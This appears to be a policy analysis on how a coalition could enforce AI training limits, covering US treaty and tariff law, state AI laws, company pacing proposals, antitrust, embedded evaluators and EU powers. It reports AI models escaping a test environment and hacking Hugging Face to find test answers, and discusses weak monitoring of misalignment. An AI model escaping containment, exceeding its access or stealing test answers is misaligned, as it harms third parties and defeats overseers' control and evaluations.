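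In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012), Simmons reports a survey experiment on whether the United States should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. Half the respondents also read that the United States had ratified a treaty outlawing such abuse. Support for limiting it was 56% without that information and 67% with it. In Colombia, mentioning the treaty raised support from 37% to 50%. The respondents were mostly academics and students, and they did not hear anyone call the treaty obsolete, as they would if a president wanted to break it.

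The political scientist Xinyuan Dai explains why the effect varies. *Why Comply?* (2005) models a government that wants to stay in office. Whether it complies depends on the electoral influence and knowledge of the groups for and against compliance. *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006) adds that democracy doesn't always help, because the groups that lose from an agreement can vote and lobby too.

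AI companies did not clearly win such a contest in 2026, although they might have been expected to win easily. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million of campaign spending by groups opposed to strict AI rules and $44.4 million by groups that favour them. Dai's model also gives an international inspectorate a reason to publish its findings in a form that American voters and journalists can use, since they may act on them more than foreign ministries would.

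Sceptics can object that countries mostly join agreements they would have kept anyway, as Downs and colleagues argued about arms control. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein re-examined Simmons's study of a monetary commitment to the IMF. After adjusting for the conditions that led countries to sign, she found that the commitment itself had little effect.

This objection is strong when Congress first passes a limit, because a majority already wants the limit. It is weaker a few years later, when a new president may want to exceed it. That president would have to change or evade a law that the previous president's supporters wrote, which takes time.

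### How the United States makes and leaves agreements

| Form | Who approves it | Who can end it | What stays in American law afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice, the president | Any statute that Congress passed to carry it out |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority of each house | Disputed, but probably the president | The same |
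| Executive agreement | The president | Any president | Usually nothing |

The United States needs the Senate's approval to join a treaty, but that requirement doesn't make leaving much harder. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed their consent. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding whether he did. Four justices thought it was a political dispute that courts should stay out of. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not yet opposed the president.

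Congress has since tried to oppose a withdrawal in advance. A December 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and bars funding for an unapproved withdrawal. No court has ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 2019 Congress had imposed a milder restriction, requiring 120 days' notice before the United States announced its departure from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The first Trump administration announced the departure in May 2020 without giving that notice, and the Justice Department then declared the requirement unconstitutional.

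American judges may also be unable to enforce a treaty. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, whom it had not told of their right to contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because Congress had never made such rulings binding in American law. It also held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas to obey. The coalition should therefore care more about having a statute implementing the agreement than about the agreement's form. The statute remains in force after a president withdraws from the agreement, unless Congress has written it to expire.

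### The 2026 tariff ruling

The most recent major test of whether US courts can constrain a president concerned tariffs. In February and April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports during an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports that on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this law does not authorise any tariffs. Two justices whom Trump had appointed joined the majority, and he ended the tariffs after the ruling.

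Trump also replaced the tariffs within days. He imposed a 10% tariff from 24 February to 24 July under a 1974 law that allows a temporary import charge when the country has a serious balance-of-payments deficit. The government itself had earlier told an appeals court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits. A trade court ruled in May that the new tariff was unlawful too, but it gave relief only to the companies in that case, as James (2026) reports in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit*. The government appealed, and the tariff ran until it expired. Trump has since imposed other tariffs under different laws.

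Importers can at least get their money back. By August, the government had repaid more than $115 billion of the $166 billion it owed them for the emergency tariffs, according to *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026). It was still resisting refunds for importers who had not sued.

The ruling gives an AI coalition reason to hope that American judges will rule against a president, but much less reason to hope that they will do so in time. Lower courts had found the emergency tariffs unlawful, but they suspended their own rulings during the appeals, so the worldwide tariffs lasted more than ten months after Trump announced them. As with the steel tariffs, that is long enough to finish a prohibited training run, which a court cannot undo the way it can order tariffs refunded.

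The tariff case was also unusually favourable to the challengers. Everyone involved agreed that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, whereas a president who allowed a secret military training run would claim authority as commander-in-chief. Importers also had a clear right to sue because they had lost money. A citizen worried about AI probably would not, because federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury.

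A president can also undermine a legal limit by not enforcing it. In 2024, Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and the app stayed available for the year it took to arrange a sale. Judges rarely order the government to prosecute someone, so a training limit that only the Justice Department could enforce would depend on the president's willingness to enforce it.

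### American AI law in December 2026

No federal law limits how large or capable a model an American company may train. States have gone further, but mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

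These laws constrain companies, not the federal government, so they could not stop a training run by the Pentagon itself. They might still help a coalition. California, for example, could adopt the coalition's training limit as state law for companies that do business there, although Congress could override it. The state has kept a similar arrangement despite federal opposition. It linked its market for carbon emission permits with Quebec's in 2014 and kept the link after the first Trump administration announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. The administration sued to end the link in 2019 and lost in a federal district court the next year.

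Trump has tried to get rid of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block them for years. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but six months later states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House then offered Congress new online safety laws in exchange for overriding state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

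The most ambitious federal bill, a draft published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call (2026) reported, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. The audits would be useful to a coalition because Congress could later attach a limit to them, but they would be less useful if getting them meant three years without state rules.

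Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the midterm elections of 3 November made strong AI legislation much more likely. With a few races undecided, Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But any bill has to survive Trump's veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. An override takes two-thirds of each house, so on those numbers 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

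From January, Democrats can investigate without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on chip exports, military uses of AI and how companies test their models. A committee that demanded records of a forbidden training run might expose it sooner than foreign inspectors could, though the White House could fight the subpoena in court for months.

### Public concern and votes

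Americans say they want more caution about AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. A March 2026 NBC News poll found that 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits (Fortune, 2026). But AI ranked only 29th in importance out of 39 issues when Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people, although it had risen more than any other issue.

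The evidence from election day is mixed on whether AI changed people's votes. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victory partly to anxiety about technology. Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's conclusion seems closer to the truth, because a voter who called AI a major factor might have voted the same way anyway because of prices. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for raising their electricity bills.

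Voters had the clearest effect where they could vote on data centres directly. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Such bans could noticeably slow American AI, but a coalition could not use them as a penalty, because they would apply whether or not the US government kept its promises.

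The public would therefore disapprove of a president who broke an international training limit, but might not vote on the issue. His political risk would be greater if the breach visibly hurt something voters already cared about, such as farm exports. This is partly why foreign governments aim tariffs at particular states.

### China's internal checks

China regulates its AI companies closely. Since August 2023, firms have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The rules don't cover models that a company doesn't release to the public, so they would not stop a secret training run. They also don't restrain the Communist Party's leaders. The courts answer to the Party, and the full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill.

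China's leaders do face some pressure from inside the system. Senior officials compete for influence, scientists advise them, and large protests can affect policy. In late 2022 the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within two weeks of protests in several cities, although the restrictions were also failing and expensive. Outsiders can reach some of the scientists and companies, but a law in force since 2017 puts foreign campaign groups under police supervision, and Chinese campaigners could not sue the leadership to enforce a limit on AI training.

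Chiba and Fang (2014) argue in *Institutional Opposition, Regime Accountability, and International Conflict* that opposition from an international organisation restrains a government more if that government is accountable at home. Their theory is about military crises, but it suggests that a finding against Washington would have more effect than the same finding against Beijing.

American negotiators would see this as a reason to demand tougher inspections in China. Chinese negotiators could reply that American checks also make American promises unreliable, since the Senate may reject a treaty and the next president may leave it. Both complaints are fair. An American statute could partly address the American complaint by suspending the limit if the inspectorate, rather than the president, found a Chinese breach.

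### What Congress should enact first

Before relying on an American signature, the partners should ask for a statute that makes large training runs illegal without a licence, including runs by federal agencies and their contractors. A developer could not lawfully start a run while waiting for a licence, so delay would restrain it, whereas delay in the courts allowed the tariffs to continue. The statute should require the licensing agency to publish its reasons, so that a judge could overturn a licence granted under pressure from the White House.

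The statute should let state governments and rival developers sue a company that trains without a licence, so that the limit can be enforced even if the Justice Department refuses to act. A rival that kept to the limit could plausibly show that it lost business. The statute should also leave state AI laws in place and provide that no existing emergency power overrides the limit. Any new emergency exception should lapse after a few weeks unless Congress renews it.

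Congress should forbid withdrawal without its consent, as it did for NATO, and keep the licence requirement in force even if a president withdraws anyway. The second provision is safer because it does not depend on who has the power to end a treaty. A president willing to defy the courts could still ignore it, but would need the company's staff and suppliers to break American law too.

Trump would probably veto such a statute. A ban on spending federal money on unlicensed runs might have a better chance as part of the annual defence bill, which is how the NATO restriction passed, but it would not cover runs that companies fund themselves. The partners could agree to take on their own duties only when the full statute takes effect. Until then, they should assume that an American promise may end when the president who made it leaves office.

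## Holding the leading AI company to a shared limit

A limit shared by companies should be easier to enforce than one shared by states, because every company is subject to a government. Regulators can fine a developer, customers can leave it, and a cloud provider can switch off its servers. In 2026 the leading American developers began to discuss such a limit in public. By early December several of them wanted one, but they had not agreed on what it should measure, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

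### From a staff statement to a plan

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Some outsiders doubted that the suggestion was serious. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wanted to keep developing AI at full speed.

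In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached a level of risk it called "critical". Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI was the only judge of whether it had, and it did not confirm either way.

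On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They wrote that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording.

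On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought another year or two of safety research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

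The plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the company but does not require it to slow down.

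Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join, citing liability and competition (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposals either, although the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, called the industry's new caution responsible. Meta's absence matters because a company not bound by the limit could use the time to catch up with those that are.

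### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, as ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

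American law makes a similar distinction. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but the courts protect companies that jointly petition the government. The July statement was therefore fairly safe legally, but a private agreement to delay a model might not be.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, despite its argument that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A case closer to that of an AI coalition began in 1969, when the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled that year without admitting it.

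The subscribers who sued still have to prove that the AI companies made an agreement, and the fact that several executives praised an essay on the same day is weak evidence of one. Courts have sometimes inferred a conspiracy when competitors accepted an open invitation to a common plan, but the subscribers would probably also have to show that development slowed and that this harmed them. No court appears to have ruled on these questions by early December.

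Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. He may be right about sharing safety tests, which carries little legal risk. But if the companies agreed on a limit and on a joint penalty for whoever exceeded it, they would look much more like a cartel, and strengthening their private enforcement would further weaken their legal position.

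The president could help AI companies make a pacing agreement without waiting for Congress. The Defense Production Act lets competitors make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government has to supervise the agreement, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive option would achieve its purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A pacing agreement might qualify, but the companies would then depend on the White House to keep it in force.

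### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a much looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

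The accord sets no limit on capability or speed, which may explain why Zuckerberg could sign it, and it has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

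On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee required by the accord is meant to address this kind of failure, but it would need directors willing to overrule the chief executive.

A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, so a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it would risk a lawsuit. That risk is small while the president who controls the commission's majority favours self-policing. It would grow under a president who wanted to use the law, especially if the companies had made specific promises.

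### What a capability limit would measure

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits and promise not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. He also wanted developers to check one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law that would require risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier more generally.

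On 30 November Altman and Brockman endorsed Pachocki's approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

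OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token. If the model assigns the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss, L, is the average of this over a long test text, and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

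OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The models' loss on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for models that began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. All that progress spans a loss range of 0.23, so a measurement error of a few hundredths would matter a good deal.

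One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than training compute is that a fixed limit does not weaken as developers find more efficient methods, because perplexity measures the result of pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who made a similar point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

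Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A company could therefore make a much better model without changing its loss. Kaplan worried that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

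The companies' scores are also not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own private code. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. A developer close to the limit would want a worse score, and could still cheat to get one by leaving material like the test out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later.

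In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict how much compute a company spends on making its models more capable. The company could use the rest for safety research or serving customers. Deciding which work counts is difficult because companies would relabel whatever they could to avoid the limit. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up progress. Such a rule would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and an evaluator with access to a company's computing records could probably apply it.

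Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Testing the finished models is an alternative, but it is becoming less reliable. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew.

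A shared limit would probably need several of these measures, with a rule for what happens when their results conflict. The type of limit also affects which companies it holds back. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, whereas a limit on the rate of progress slows everyone and preserves the leader's advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore disagree about which type to adopt even if they agreed on every safety principle.

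### Who could punish a company that broke ranks

| Who | Tool | Legal basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Withdraw access to their own models | Terms of service | Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 |
| Customers | Switch to another developer | Freedom to end a contract | Users deleted ChatGPT in large numbers after OpenAI's Pentagon deal in early 2026 |
| Investors | Withhold money, replace directors or sue | Company and securities law | A small fund won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 |
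| Staff | Resign or report a breach | Employment and whistleblower law | More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in November 2023 |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Stop deliveries or suspend service | Supply contracts | Amazon took the social network Parler offline in January 2021 |
| Home government | Block a release or cancel contracts | Export control and procurement law | Washington delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 |
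| Foreign regulators | Restrict a product or fine its maker | The EU's AI Act and data protection law | Italy stopped ChatGPT from serving Italians for about a month in 2023 |

Rivals have the strongest motive to object to a breach, but antitrust law makes it hard for them to punish it together. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that refused to supply shops selling copied designs, even though the guild said it was only protecting its members from theft. Each company could still decide on its own to stop dealing with the offender. It could also resume the race. A frontier company can make that threat much more believably than a middle power with no frontier developer, but carrying it out would mean abandoning the limit.

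Customers and investors might well reward a company for breaching the limit. Its product would presumably be better, and Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a breach raised that valuation by 5%, OpenAI's owners would gain $70 billion.

Securities law could shift incentives a little. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A general warning like this mostly protects the company, because investors can hardly complain later that it hid the danger. But if Anthropic specifically stated that it observes a named limit, investors could sue if that turned out to be false.

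Employees can act faster than either group, and they are likely to know about a breach first. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring Altman back after the board removed him. Many of them also stood to make a lot of money from their shares. The July statement is more encouraging, although nobody lost a job for signing it and the signers did not commit to leaving.

Cloud providers could stop a training run within hours, but halting the supply of new chips could not. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, the social network was offline for about a month, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore it. Cutting off a leading AI company would be much harder for the provider. Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Google also competes with it. Providers would be more likely to act if their contracts already required them to suspend service after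 an agreed evaluator found a breach. Congress would probably have to require such a clause, because a provider that insisted on it alone would lose customers to its competitors.

### What embedded evaluators can see and say

Any of these groups would need to know that a breach had happened. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff members now had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

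A first real test of these rights came on 20 October, when METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also disclosed that examples missing from the public version of the report had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an evaluator under the company's control would be unlikely to publish.

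METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of METR's rights. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which a pacing limit would need to track. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they rested on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

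That reason is hard to dismiss, because rivals might learn how to commit a breach from a report detailed enough to prove one. But the other companies would then have to act on METR's finding without seeing all the evidence. A government office or a small panel of cleared experts could read the full version and check whether the evidence supported the finding. METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI would also make it a good choice to hold the secret test text.

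Critics say the arrangement is too weak to matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because the government requires bank supervision and can enforce it with heavy fines. Karpf also expects evaluators to be outmatched or to end up working for the company, since Anthropic offers around $400,000 a year even for entry-level jobs. SE Gyges, whom Karpf cites, argues that METR is short of staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

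METR's October review makes the worry about independence less convincing, at least for now, but the objection about authority is stronger. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a limit, but it cannot stop a training run, and Anthropic could end METR's access if the findings became too embarrassing. A law could prevent such a cutoff by making evaluator access a condition of training large models and requiring the company to give a regulator its reasons before removing an evaluator.

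### European powers and American pressure

The European Union has more developed powers over these companies than any other foreign authority. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

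A fine alone would not deter a large breach. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would match the $70 billion gain in the earlier example only if the company's revenue were about $2.3 trillion. The power to keep a model out of the European market matters more. But the duties generally begin when a developer places a model on that market, so a company could avoid them by training a model above the limit and using it only for its own research in California. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

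The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these powers in their first four months. That is not surprising, since its case against Musk's social network X, under a different digital law, took two years to result in a €120 million fine in December 2025. Companies can limit their exposure to fines by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

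The US government has opposed European technology rules from the start. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code. That August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. After the fine on X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States. Breton, a former European commissioner, had helped write the law under which X was fined.

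An American company that broke a shared limit could therefore hope that its government would treat a European penalty as an attack on the United States. The Commission would be more likely to keep its penalty in place if other American companies had signed the same limit and said publicly that the offender had broken it.

### When Washington punished a company for keeping a limit

The US government has far more power over an American developer than any foreign regulator does, but it may use that power for purposes other than enforcing a shared limit. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law already governed its conduct and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces used what they had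 bought.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

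Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. The courts gave Anthropic partial protection fairly quickly, but by then the government had shown every other developer how it might respond to a refusal.

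Here the government punished a company for keeping a limit, and a rival was ready to take its place. The same could happen with pacing. A president who wanted a more capable military model could threaten a company that refused to train it and offer the work to a competitor. The companies could resist more easily if they had all accepted the same limit, though the Pentagon could still look for a developer outside the group.

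The government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June over security concerns. It later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials thought the model had similar abilities. Nolan reports that the administration made these decisions with few rules and little transparency. A coalition should want this power available against a company that breaks a limit, but only after an independent finding of a violation and with published reasons. These conditions would make it harder for a president to use the power to settle other disputes.

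### Whether the leaders are writing rules for themselves

Critics of the pacing plans think the leading companies are choosing rules that suit them. Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. A law requiring tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out would burden it little and its rivals more. A speed limit would also help preserve Anthropic's lead, if it still had one. OpenAI's preference for a ceiling would help a company that was behind, so the suspicion applies to both companies.

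Anthropic gave critics a good example in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It had made some version of that promise since 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. The July signatories used the same reasoning, and it may well be right. But Anthropic still abandoned a limit when keeping it risked letting competitors get ahead, and an agreement with rivals would have to prevent that.

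On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November the center had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor, but that does not explain why so many others signed.

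Amodei replies that a leading company can raise standards across the industry. He says that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rivals become more interested in the practice when they hear this. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does this but considers its safety standards badly inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company does not have to be in first place to set an example.

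Some of Amodei's proposals go against his company's interests. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting a company escape liability for harm just because it complied with a federal AI law.

In its February policy, Anthropic kept one conditional promise, to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That would restrain the leader, the member a coalition most needs to restrain, but Anthropic itself decides whether each condition holds. It could let METR make both judgments without waiting for its rivals, Congress or an antitrust waiver.

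## A worked test: the United States breaks a training limit

Suppose the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada have agreed to ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, the loosest limit in the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. On 1 March 2027 an American company secretly starts a run twice that size, with the White House's approval. The other six members have to detect the run, agree that it breaks the agreement and impose a penalty, preferably before the run is over.

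The company would not need any new chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 580,000 Nvidia H100s, about 4% of the AI chips in the United States, could finish the run in 100 days. The company could also pass off much of the work as research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training of models it released.

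### Estimating the delays

The test assumes training takes 100 days. Epoch AI lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. But a company that wanted to finish before anyone reacted would presumably use more chips and keep the run short.

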